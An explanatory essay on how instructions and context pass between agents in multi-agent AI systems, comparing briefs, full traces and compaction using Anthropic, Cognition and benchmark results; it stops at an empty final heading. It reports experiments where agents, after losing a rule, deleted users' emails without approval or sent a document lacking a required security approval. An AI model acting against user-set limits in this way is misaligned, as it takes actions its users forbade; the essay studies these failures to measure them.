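# What developers' reports on multi-agent AI systems show about handoffs between agents

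## What passes between AI agents at a handoff, and when is it faithful?

A multi-agent AI system splits one task among several AI agents. An agent in this sense is a language model working in a loop: it reads its instructions, calls a tool such as a search engine or a file editor, reads the result, and carries on until it finishes. In a common arrangement one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Each part goes to a subagent. (Developers' names vary. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls the orchestrator a lead agent, and Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, calls it a manager.)

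Each agent works in its own context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Developers measure it in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. An agent's trace is the full record of its work so far, including its messages, tool calls, results and edits. When a subagent starts, it has no information from the orchestrator's trace except what the system sends it.

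A handoff is any point at which one agent's work or instructions become another agent's input. The agent that acts on that input is the receiver. Ordinary delegation has two handoffs. First, the orchestrator gives the subagent a task, often as a brief, which is a condensed instruction written in place of the orchestrator's trace. The subagent then returns its result, usually as a summary of what it did and found. In a takeover, the receiver continues another agent's unfinished task. Handoff fidelity is how far the instructions, facts and limits that held before a handoff still guide the work after it.

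Much of the evidence on lost instructions comes from compaction, a process closely related to the handoff. When a long-running agent fills its context window, the software around it has a model summarize the history, then discards the history and continues from the summary. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, counts compaction, takeovers and subagents' reports as one operation, because each time a short text replaces the experience it describes. That seems right for most purposes, but unlike a compaction summary, which lets the same agent continue the same job, a brief is for a new agent that gets only part of the job, so its writer has to leave things out deliberately.

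### A migration with a late restriction

In an invented case, a user asks an orchestrator to move a company's customer database from one database program to another. The next two turns settle the hosting and the hours of downtime. In the third, the user adds that the agents must leave the billing table alone because the finance team is still closing the quarter. The orchestrator agrees, lists the twelve tables, runs a trial conversion that fails on an old date format, and assigns the conversion to a subagent, the worker.

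If the system passes on the full trace, the worker sees all of this, including the restriction in the user's own words and the reason for it, somewhere among the table listings and error messages. Some toolkits do this by default. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of the documentation for its agent-building kit, the new agent sees the entire previous conversation unless the developer changes the setting. *Multi Agent*, from the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing framework Inspect, describes the same default, except that Inspect removes system messages, the standing instructions that configure each agent. A rule that the operator put in a system message can therefore be missing from even a nominally full trace.

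A worker that receives only a brief might be told to convert twelve listed tables, fix the old date format first, and report any table that fails. These instructions are clear, but they leave out the user's restriction on billing, so the worker will probably disrupt the finance team's quarter. The orchestrator could have mentioned the restriction, but the design doesn't require it to. In Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, an ordinary subagent starts without the parent's conversation, and the parent can pass content down only through the prompt it writes. Most subagents also load the project's standing instruction files, so the restriction would have been more likely to reach the worker if the user had written it there instead of in the chat. For subagents that skip those files, Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that must get through, such as an instruction to ignore a particular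 folder.

Attaching the user's first request to the brief makes things slightly worse here. That request concerns the whole customer database and contains no exception, so the worker now has the user's own authority to convert all twelve tables. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, considers this fix and rejects it, arguing that real conversations run over many turns and that any detail in them may change how a subtask should be read.

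The remaining design sends a brief plus files that the worker can open, so what the worker can learn depends on what those files contain. *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for running computer simulations, passes only documents with a fixed layout between agents, not their message histories. Its executing agent gets the simulation plan and never sees the original problem description again. An engineer approves both documents and so has a chance to notice a missing restriction. *You don't need long context* (2026) proposes storing a record of every message and providing a tool for reading selected parts of it. In the migration, that record would contain the billing restriction, but a worker with a clear brief would have little reason to look for it.

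One experiment gives some reason to doubt that files are a remedy. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) saved the complete history to disk before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary. On three benchmarks of long coding and research tasks, this did no better than the plain summary, and one model did worse with it on one benchmark. But the scores measure progress on the task, so they don't show whether the file preserved any rules that the summary lost.

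The worker must then report its result to the orchestrator, which has the restriction in its context window. If the worker reports that it converted twelve tables without errors, the orchestrator might notice that the twelve include billing. If it reports only that the conversion succeeded, the orchestrator has no sign that billing was included. In Anthropic's design, the parent receives only the subagent's final message, not its intermediate steps, and may condense that message again when answering the user.

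### The cost of a long trace and the risk of a short brief

Sending everything would settle what the worker has been told, but it would make the prompt much longer. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents partway through a task and had other agents take over. The successor's first prompt had a median length of about 7,200 characters with no history, 9,800 with summary notes and 87,000 with the raw trace. The trace added roughly thirty times as much text as the notes.

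A longer handoff takes more tokens to read, but a shorter one may not save tokens overall, because a receiver without the history may spend tokens working it out again. When a subagent inherits the whole conversation, which Anthropic calls a fork, its first request can reuse text that the system has already processed for the parent. This makes a fork cheaper than a fresh subagent for tasks that need the same background.

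A long trace can also distract. *MIRAGE* (2026) collects earlier findings that a model may fail to use information that is in its context window, and *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) cites work in which a model's own earlier replies were unnecessary for what came next, or harmed it. Whether a trace helps seems to depend on which model wrote it and which model reads it. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), Ganz, Nacson and colleagues found that when one model began a coding task and another finished it, a weaker model's trace burdened a stronger receiver, while a stronger model's trace helped a weaker one.

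Less context is not better in general. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 with the same files and surrounding software, one with a context window of one million tokens and the other with 200,000. The version with the larger window stayed ahead throughout 12-hour runs, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 at the end. This counts against the idea that notes and files make a long context window redundant, although the result concerns one agent's window and not a handoff.

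A short brief risks omitting instructions, and some kinds are more likely to be lost than others. Salle and colleagues took 269 user constraints from real coding sessions and checked which ones survived the next compaction. Requirements about what to build disappeared 6.2% of the time, compared with 36.8% for instructions about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, and an agent can continue without a prohibition. The billing restriction is such a prohibition, and if the orchestrator has compacted its own history before writing the brief, the restriction might already be gone. Writing the brief carefully would not restore it.

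### Three questions about fidelity

It would be convenient to ask simply whether a handoff worked. That question runs together three others, and they can have different answers:

- Retention: did the message contain the information?
- Compliance: did the receiver act on it?
- Outcome: did the final result meet the user's request?

In an experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Lost in Context Compaction*, compaction often removed a rule without causing visible harm. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, with the rule "don't act until I tell you to", and let compaction occur partway through. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule, and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the rule in 28 of those 30 sessions, and in the other two the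 agent broke the rule even though the summary had kept it. The rule was also lost in 47 sessions without deletions, where checking only the inbox would have found nothing wrong. When the user's next message restated the rule, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

Retention is hard to judge because a message can keep the topic of an instruction but lose its force. For example, if the orchestrator's brief says that finance would rather deal with billing later, it still mentions billing but has turned a prohibition into a preference. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether information is available from whether it can constrain the next action. In the paper's illustration, a reviewer flags a missing security approval, the handoff describes the approval as a formality, and the receiving agent acknowledges the gap but asks to send the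 document anyway. A search for the word "approval" would miss this failure because the word is still in the handoff.

Following the restriction doesn't guarantee the intended outcome either. The worker could leave the billing table alone but renumber the customers in another table, so that every invoice points to the wrong person. It could also leave billing untouched without having been given the restriction, because an error stopped it before it got there.

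Each question needs its own measurement. Measuring retention means comparing the message with a list of what it ought to contain. Liu builds small game worlds with known rules, so that a reader model can mark each rule in an agent's note as right, wrong or absent. Measuring compliance requires a log of what the receiver did, and measuring the outcome requires tests or the user's own verdict. Benchmarks mostly report a success rate, which measures the outcome only as far as the tests cover what the user wanted. In the migration, a worker that converted billing would still pass an automatic test that all twelve tables load correctly.

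### Notation, and what a fair test holds fixed

Write $T$ for the trace up to the handoff, $f$ for the rule that turns the trace into a message, and $h$ for the message itself, the handoff:

$$h = f(T)$$

Let $b$ be the brief that the orchestrator writes, $u_1$ the user's first request, and $p$ a set of pointers to files. The four designs are then four choices of $f$:

- full trace: $f(T) = T$
- brief: $f(T) = b$
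- brief plus first request: $f(T) = (b, u_1)$
- brief plus files: $f(T) = (b, p)$

The restriction is the user's fourth message, $u_4$. Only the full trace guarantees that $h$ contains it. In the other designs, whether $h$ contains it depends on $b$. Adding $u_1$ doesn't change this, and adding $p$ changes what the worker could find out but not what it starts with.

Sometimes $f$ is code. OpenAI lets developers attach an "input filter", a function that takes the existing history and returns what the next agent will see, and provides one that removes all tool calls. Such a filter always gives the same output for the same history. When a model writes the brief, the same trace can produce a brief that includes the billing restriction on one run and omits it on the next, so running each design only once shows very little.

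A test of fidelity changes $f$ and holds the task, the trace, the receiver and the budget fixed. If $S(h)$ is the score that the receiver earns after getting message $h$, on any of the three questions, the quantity of interest is the average difference over many runs and tasks:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[S(f_1(T))] - \mathbb{E}[S(f_2(T))]$$

Holding each item fixed rules out a rival explanation. If two systems each generate their own trace, one may do better because its orchestrator planned better. If the receivers differ, the results of Ganz and colleagues suggest that the ranking of the messages may differ too. A receiver can also learn a good deal from half-finished files. KC and Budathoki therefore froze the code at the moment of interruption and gave every successor the same copy. Finally, a design that uses more tokens may perform better because it did more work, whatever its messages contained.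 A budget-matched comparison allows each design the same number of tokens, and a fair count includes the tokens used to write the brief and read the trace.

Researchers call an experiment of this kind an ablation because it changes or removes one component, holds the rest fixed and measures the difference. In Liu's ablation, two chains of agents play the same games, and each agent leaves its successor a note of at most 300 characters. Both chains use the same model and the same request for the note. In one chain, the writer can draw only on the previous note and its own attempt, while in the other it can also read the records of all earlier attempts. If the second chain scores higher, the cause must be the writers' access to those records.

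An engineering report is a company's own published account of building and running a system, usually a blog post. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which describes delegation by brief, is one, and so is Yan's post for Cognition, which argues for sharing full traces. These reports draw on real users and real failures, which few benchmark experiments can offer. But a team improving a product has no reason to change one thing at a time. If it rewrites the prompts, swaps the model and lengthens the briefs in the same month, it can't attribute a better score to $f$.

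## What did Anthropic's report on its research system measure?

On 13 June 2025 Anthropic published its engineering report on Research, a Claude feature that answers open-ended questions by searching the web and the user's connected files. Anthropic describes the system's briefs in some detail and gives several numbers, but none of them measures a handoff. Nearly every number compares a different pair of things, so it takes some care to work out what each one measures.

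### How the system answers a question

When a question comes in, the lead agent (the orchestrator) works out an approach and saves its plan to a memory outside its context window, so that the plan isn't lost when the system truncates the context past 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then starts several subagents at once, usually three to five, and gives each a task. Each subagent searches the web, often using three or more tools in parallel, assesses the results, adjusts its next query and returns its findings. The lead agent combines these and decides whether it has enough. If not, it can start more subagents or change its strategy. At the end, the system passes the findings to a separate citation agent, which reads the source documents and the draft and marks the source of each claim.

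Handoffs therefore occur at the brief, the return of findings and the citation step. The saved plan resembles a handoff because, like a compaction summary, it stands in for history that the system may have discarded. But only the lead agent reads it, so no other agent takes over.

In this version, the lead agent waited for a whole batch of subagents to finish before continuing. It couldn't redirect a subagent midway, and the subagents couldn't consult each other, so a bad brief went uncorrected until the subagent had finished acting on it.

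When the lead agent writes its first briefs, though, it has little more than a question and a plan, so there is little history to lose. Willison's blog post about the report, *Anthropic*, quotes the prompt that Anthropic published for the lead agent. Under that prompt, the lead agent is to plan quickly, then create subagents (typically three) and leave any long series of tool calls to them. Passing instructions down is therefore easier in research than in the database migration. Passing findings back up is harder, since a subagent may read far more than it returns.

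### What goes into a brief

According to Anthropic, each subagent needs four things:

- an objective
- an output format
- guidance on which tools and sources to use
- clear boundaries for the task

At first, the lead agent gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic learned from such briefs that subagents needed more detailed instructions. It doesn't report how often such problems occurred, or how much less often they occurred once the briefs got longer.

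Unlike the loss of the billing restriction, this failure probably happened because the lead agent hadn't divided the work clearly in the first place. Nothing suggests that the user had said which years to cover, or that the lead agent had this information and left it out. Sending each subagent the full trace might not have helped, because three identical traces wouldn't show which subagent should do what. A brief has to contain decisions as well as a selection from the history, and some of the advice about good briefs is about making those decisions.

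Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, so Anthropic wrote rules about effort into the lead agent's prompt. The rules called for one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

Anthropic recommends that subagents store some kinds of output, such as code, reports and charts, in an external system and send the lead agent only a reference. It says this limits the "game of telephone", in which each retelling loses something. This is sensible, since a stored report can't lose a paragraph when the lead agent paraphrases it. But Anthropic reports no measurement of the benefit, and in cases like the migration, an orchestrator that never opens the stored file can't notice a converted billing table in it.

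### What each number compares

In the report's best-known result, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research evaluation. Anthropic illustrates this with a request to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system split the companies among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. This task suits delegation unusually well because a subagent looking up one company's board needs to know almost nothing about the others. Anthropic does not report either system's score, the number of questions, or how many tokens each system used.

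Anthropic also analyzed performance on a separate test, BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. It found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. The result is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say whether the scores belonged to single questions, whole runs or different system designs.

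The brief could matter for more than 5%. A clear brief might lead a subagent to search longer, and its benefit would then appear under token use. And if all the runs had similar briefs, the analysis could not show how much the brief matters.

Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 produced a larger performance gain than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

In practice, agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many. Both figures are relative to a chat, so neither directly compares a multi-agent system with a single agent.

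Anthropic also cut research time for complex questions by up to 90%, compared with its earlier agents, which searched sequentially. It did this by having the lead agent start subagents in parallel and having the subagents use several tools in parallel. The 90% figure is the best case and reflects the combined effect of both changes.

Anthropic began testing with about 20 queries that reflected real use. It argues that small test sets are enough early on, because a prompt change might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. This argument holds for improvements that large, but not for small ones.

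For grading, Anthropic settled on a single call to a language model, which gave each output a score from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail. The rubric had five parts:

- factual accuracy: do the claims match the sources?
- citation accuracy: do the cited sources match the claims?
- completeness: does the answer cover everything requested?
- source quality: does it prefer primary sources?
- tool efficiency: did the system use the right tools a reasonable number of times?

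The judge's scores mostly measure the outcome. The completeness score might reveal that a topic was lost between the user and a subagent, but the judge doesn't check whether a brief contained the user's instructions or whether a subagent followed the brief. Human testers found problems that the automated tests missed, such as early agents choosing content farms over academic papers, and Anthropic added advice on source quality to the prompts.

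Anthropic built an agent that tries out a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrites the tool's description. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. This result is closer to the subject of handoffs than the better-known figures are, because the change was to text that an agent reads before acting. However, that text was a tool description, not a handoff, and the result measures only speed.

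### What the 90.2% leaves open

Suppose that the evaluation produces an ordinary percentage score, and write $s_1$ for the single agent's score and $s_m$ for the multi-agent system's. A relative gain of 90.2% means

$$s_m = 1.902 \times s_1$$

The same relative improvement of about 90% could mean that the single agent scored 10% and the multi-agent system 19%, still failing about four times out of five, or that they scored 40% and 76%. The only firm limit is that the single agent can't have scored above about 53%, because the multi-agent system can't score above 100%.

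It is unclear whether "by 90.2%" means a relative improvement or a difference in percentage points. In a later document, Anthropic describes a rise from 74.8% to 87.0% as a 12.2% improvement, which is the difference in percentage points. If the 90.2% were also in points, the single agent would have scored below 10% and the team above 90%. That seems unlikely, but Anthropic didn't publish the two scores that would settle it.

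The token figures imply that a multi-agent system used roughly 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent (15 divided by 4). These figures are averages over whatever people asked each kind of system to do, and users may well send harder questions to the multi-agent one, so the ratio on the internal evaluation could be quite different. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a benchmark where such averages were misleading. Its single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as its multi-agent runs because the single-agent tasks included the kind that used the most tokens.

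The two systems differed in more than token use. The multi-agent system had several context windows instead of one, searched in parallel instead of in sequence, and used a different model for the searching. Its prompts must also have differed, since only it had to delegate. The 90.2% is the combined effect of all these differences.

More basically, the evaluation doesn't compare two ways of writing a brief, because the single agent has no subagent to write to. The 90.2% gain is net of any harm from the handoffs. The briefs might have been nearly perfect, or they might have left out a good deal of information, with the extra searching more than making up for it.

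Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem", and that separate context windows add capacity that one agent lacks. On this view, a test that gave both designs the same number of tokens would remove the reason for having subagents. That is reasonable for anyone who needs the answer and can pay for it, and Anthropic adds that the task must be valuable enough to justify the cost. It also warns that the design is a poor fit for some work, including tasks in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, and it put most coding in that group at the time. But the better the token explanation is, the less evidence the 90.2% gain provides about briefs. If the gain came from reading more of the web, a mediocre brief that sent subagents off to read might have produced much of it.

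### Later scores from the same company

The 2025 report lacked absolute scores, but Anthropic has since published them in system cards, which describe its tests of new models. The November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports results on an internal set of difficult search problems. Opus 4.5 alone scored 74.8%. As an orchestrator with no search tool of its own, it scored 87.0% with subagents running the small model Haiku 4.5, and 92.3% with Opus 4.5 subagents, a relative gain of 23% over Opus 4.5 alone. Anthropic doesn't give the token use of either design.

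A more informative comparison in the same test kept Sonnet 4.5 as the subagents and changed only the orchestrator. The system scored 66.5% with Sonnet 4.5 as the orchestrator and 85.4% with Opus 4.5. The orchestrator writes the subagents' briefs, and better briefs may explain part of the 19-point difference. But it also decides how to divide the question and combines the conflicting answers at the end, so the difference reflects all three jobs.

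Anthropic reported results on BrowseComp itself in its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. R&D World (2026) reproduced scores for two more models from a June 2026 card, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 followed in July. The one-agent scores below for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 were calculated by subtracting the gains Anthropic gives from the multi-agent scores.

| Model | One agent | Several agents | Gain in points |
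|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.8% | 86.6% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.5% | 93.6% | 3.1 |

The gains are much smaller than 90.2%, but they don't shrink steadily as the models improve. Some of the drop since 2025 is arithmetic, because an agent that already scores 88% can't gain more than 14% in relative terms. Some may also be due to single agents becoming better at using tokens. In the Opus 4.6 tests, Anthropic let one agent keep working by repeatedly compacting its context. Raising its limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved the score considerably for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but not for the older Sonnet 4.5. This gives some support to Anthropic's 2025 argument. If the models of that summer resembled Sonnet 4.5 in this respect, giving one agent more tokens would have achieved little, and spreading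 them over subagents may have been the practical way to use them. By 2026, a single agent could use many of those tokens itself.

What several agents still offered was speed. On BrowseComp, the ten-agent Opus 5 team was 5.9 times faster than one agent with a limit of 10 million tokens, at a higher cost. (Anthropic calculated these times from token counts and measured tool time, to exclude delays on its servers.)

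The Opus 5 tests also come close to comparing handoffs. In the "team" design, every agent sees the full task description. In the "async subagents" design, each subagent sees only what the lead agent writes to it. On BrowseComp, the ten-agent team beat the best single agent by 3.1 points, and the system with subagents beat the agent with the 10-million-token limit by 2.8. On ProgramBench, where agents must rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation, the system with subagents scored highest, ahead of a five-agent team and a single agent. So relying on the lead agent's briefs did no obvious harm. But the designs differ in other ways, including how many agents they may use and who can create them. A BrowseComp task is also a single question, which the lead agent could copy into every brief, and the user doesn't change the terms in a later message.

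### What happens when researchers match the budget

Several groups of researchers have tried to remove the advantage that multi-agent systems get from using more tokens. Their experiments compare one agent with several but don't vary the content of the handoff. The results can show whether delegation is worthwhile, and they give some hints about why it isn't.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper, sets out the standard: the right comparison for a multi-agent system is the best single agent that the same total budget could buy. It also puts a price on the handoff. Suppose agents work in a chain with $L$ handoffs, each agent spends $x$ tokens on its own work, and each message is $m$ tokens long. One agent has to write the message and another has to read it, so the total cost is roughly

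$$C \approx (L+1)x + 2mL$$

If $C$ is fixed, a longer message may be more faithful, but it leaves fewer tokens for the work. Forwarding an existing trace, however, uses tokens only for reading it.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest experiment, reported in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every design the same tools and task prompts. They compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents: independent agents whose answers the system only joins together, a centralized design with an orchestrator, a decentralized design in which agents debate, and a hybrid of the last two. On average, using several agents lowered performance by 0.3%, but the effect differed greatly between tasks.

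| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (search in a fixed collection) | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

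The finance result is a relative gain of 80.8%, close to Anthropic's 90.2%. This supports Anthropic's result because it suggests that a gain of this size doesn't need a larger budget if the task divides well. In the finance task, one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings. The PlanCraft tasks don't divide. To craft a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone and crafts the item. The centralized system assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used its budget on the messages between them. On BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark most like Anthropic's product, the design with an orchestrator gained only 0.2%.

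Kim and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. Single agents failed to use something already established in the task in roughly 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8.3% for the centralized design. They attribute the lower rate to the orchestrator's synthesis of the results. This is evidence against the assumption that every handoff must lose context, but the category covers everything an agent might forget, not just the user's instructions. When they mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus, using strong models as subagents worked better than using a strong model as the orchestrator. In Anthropic's Opus 4.5 test, by contrast, the choice of orchestrator mattered more.

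It isn't clear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But in their table, the single agent and the centralized design have almost the same success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), and the single agent has about three times as many successes per token. These results can all be right only if the centralized design used about three times as many tokens. Even 15,000 tokens is far fewer than the millions that Anthropic allows in its later tests, so the study provides little evidence about very long research tasks.

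Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, begin with an argument for why one agent should win. In the notation used earlier, let $Y$ be the correct answer, $T$ the full context and $h = f(T)$ the message that another agent receives. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, says that processing information can't add to it:

$$I(Y;T) \ge I(Y;h)$$

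Here $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Anyone who can answer from the message could do equally well with the full context, by first writing the message and then reading it. The lowest possible error rate with the full context $T$ is therefore never higher than with the message $h$.

Tran and Kiela make clear that the theorem concerns an ideal reader. A real model may overlook things in a long or noisy context, and then a well-made message can be more useful than what the model takes from that context. The theorem is also hard to apply to a research system, because subagents bring in pages that the lead agent has never seen. $T$ would have to include every page that any subagent read, which might not have fitted in a window of 200,000 tokens. The theorem does apply to the migration, where the whole conversation fits in one context and the brief can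 only leave things out.

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs, using four models. The questions came from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and required combining several facts without search tools. Each system had the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning. In the main multi-agent design, a planner divides the question into steps, successive workers each get a share of the budget and pass messages forward, and a final agent combines the results. With only 100 thinking tokens, this design averaged 36.4% and the single agent 29.0%. With 500, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the main design 37.6%. At every budget above the smallest, the single agent was either best or statistically tied with the best.

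Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception to the averages at 500 tokens, scoring 66.0% on FRAMES in the multi-agent design and 60.0% alone. Tran and Kiela found that a single call to a Gemini model tends to stop thinking well before it reaches its budget, while a design with several calls produces more visible thinking under the same nominal limit. Equal limits therefore don't guarantee equal effort, which may explain some of the gap.

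*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, October 2026) has the strictest accounting so far. It studied the question in customer service, using about 7,950 simulated conversations about airline bookings, retail orders and telephone faults. It compared an ordinary single agent with a system of three agents: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that made all the changes, and a policy advisor. In each conversation, the three agents shared a limit on the tokens they could write, set at four times what the single agent needed in a fairly long conversation (the 75th percentile).

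Even with that generous token ceiling, the multi-agent system did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and subject that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 points. Some of this loss came from conversations that ran out of tokens. In the worst case, Gemini 3 Flash's score on telephone faults fell from 91.3% to 10.7%, and 68% of conversations ran out of tokens. Yang and Shi removed the ceiling for three of the weakest combinations, but the multi-agent system tied at best, using 5.5 times the tokens. The result also depended on which model played the simulated customer. Changing that model turned one tie into a 10-point gain for the multi-agent system.

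The budget counts the tokens that agents write but not those they read. This choice is defensible here because the single agent in a pilot read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so counting both would mostly have penalized the second system for loading the same instructions several times. In a test of handoffs, the same budget would favor passing on a full trace, because it would ignore the many tokens the receiving agent has to read.

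Yang and Shi also logged what happened to the orchestrator's orders, which few studies of architecture do. The database agent carried out only 680 of 2,744 orders to change a record (25%) exactly as written. Another 13% named a tool that didn't exist and 19% used the wrong names for a tool's inputs, and the system corrected these. The database agent refused or diverted a further 41% and reported back. The main cause was that only the database agent had seen the tool definitions. Forwarding the orchestrator's full trace couldn't have fixed this, because the database agent already had the information that the orchestrator lacked. When Yang and Shi showed the orchestrator the definitions in a small trial, the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders as written. They didn't repeat the full experiment with that change, so it isn't known how many of the 28 points it would have recovered.

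## What does Cognition's case for sharing full traces rest on, and what has it revised?

On 12 June 2025, the day before Anthropic described its multi-agent research system, Cognition published advice against building such systems. Yan, a Cognition co-founder, argued that an agent with only part of the earlier work will misread its task, so developers should pass on full traces. Ten months later he described several multi-agent designs in Cognition's own products, including one that he says works best when the receiving agent gets no trace.

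Anthropic's subagents mostly read, and their findings don't have to fit together exactly. But Cognition's Devin writes code, where one part can break another.

### The argument of June 2025

Yan's example is a request for a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. An orchestrator splits the job between two subagents. One has to build a moving background with pipes and hit boxes (the areas that register a collision), and the other a bird that moves up and down. The first misreads its part and starts on something like Super Mario Bros. The second produces a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and doesn't move like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

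Yan doubts that copying the user's request to both subagents would be enough. Besides the problem of long conversations, he points out that the orchestrator has probably made tool calls before deciding how to split the job, and their results may affect what each part means. His first principle is therefore to share context, and to share full traces instead of individual messages.

He then gives both subagents the full trace, but the example fails again. The bird and the background have different visual styles because neither subagent can see what the other is doing. His second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results. For example, a subagent that draws a bird in pixel art has chosen a visual style without being instructed to.

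In steps, the argument runs:

1. An agent has to interpret its part of a task, and any earlier message or tool result may affect the interpretation.
2. A message that contains only some of the trace may omit the detail that mattered.
3. Agents also make decisions that nobody has written down, and work based on conflicting decisions doesn't fit together.
4. Agents working in parallel can't see each other's decisions.
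5. Developers should therefore rule out, by default, any design that withholds the trace or lets agents decide things out of each other's sight.

The simplest design that passes is what Yan calls a single-threaded agent, which does everything in order in one continuous context. For tasks that outgrow the context window, he suggests adding a second model that compresses the history into key details, events and decisions. Cognition had trained its own small model for this.

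Yan doesn't report a success rate for any of these designs or say how many briefs went wrong. His Flappy Bird example is invented. Otherwise he relies on experience, and two of his examples come from real products.

The first is the "edit-apply" model. In 2024, many large models were bad at producing edits in the strict format that software needs. Coding tools, including Devin, often had a large model describe the change in prose and a small model rewrite the file. The small model sometimes made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, a single model more often did both jobs. The briefs did fail here, but the small model was also worse at interpreting text, and a more capable one might have made the right edit from the same description.

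His other example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. As of June 2025, its subagents usually answered questions and wrote no code, and the main agent never worked in parallel with them. Yan interprets Anthropic's design as a response to subagents lacking the context to do more than answer a well-defined question. He also says that keeping a subagent's searching out of the main agent's history lets the main agent run for longer, which is a reason for the subagent to pass back less than its full trace.

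### What a full trace can't contain

The Flappy Bird example supports the first principle less than it seems to. In its first version, the user asks only for a Flappy Bird clone. A subagent that had read that request would have been unlikely to start on Super Mario, so copying the request to it would probably have been enough. The case for sharing the full trace rests on the point about long conversations, which the late billing restriction illustrates better.

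In the second version, sharing the trace fails because the first subagent chooses pixel art after the handoff. Both subagents start from the same trace $T$, which doesn't contain that choice, so no rule $f$ for turning $T$ into a message could have passed it on. One agent could instead do both parts, or the second subagent could wait and look at the finished bird. The orchestrator could also choose the style in advance and put it in both briefs, which would keep the work parallel and require no trace. So the second principle supports having a single writer or making shared decisions early, but not sharing traces.

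Yan comes close to this himself in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, a write-up of a session with him. He grants that full context doesn't stop parallel workers from conflicting and describes planning as a form of context management. An agent that commits to a structure at the start doesn't have to keep recompressing what it knows for the next agent.

The single-threaded design still has a lossy handoff. Its compression model performs a kind of compaction, and the agent loses whatever the model leaves out. Taken strictly, the first principle would forbid this. Yan says compression is hard to get right and that it takes investment to work out which information matters. For a long task, then, he offers a choice between a brief for another agent now and a summary for the same agent later. The summary may well be safer, because Cognition can train one compressor for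 one purpose, but the findings of Salle and colleagues on lost prohibitions come from this kind of summary.

Three months later, Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) described how such summaries can fail. The new model wrote notes to itself in files without being asked, especially near the end of its context window, and Cognition tried relying on those notes instead of its own compression system. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and Devin's performance fell. Cognition writes that the model "didn't know what it didn't know". In some sessions, the model used more tokens on summaries than on the problem.

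This comes closer to a test of $f$ than anything in Yan's post, since Cognition tried two ways of condensing the history in the same product. However, it published no figures comparing them. The 12% improvement it reports on an internal evaluation is for the whole rebuild with the new model. Cognition also thought better prompting would probably improve the notes, so the result may reflect untuned prompting more than a limit on what a model can write for itself.

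### A reviewer that starts with nothing

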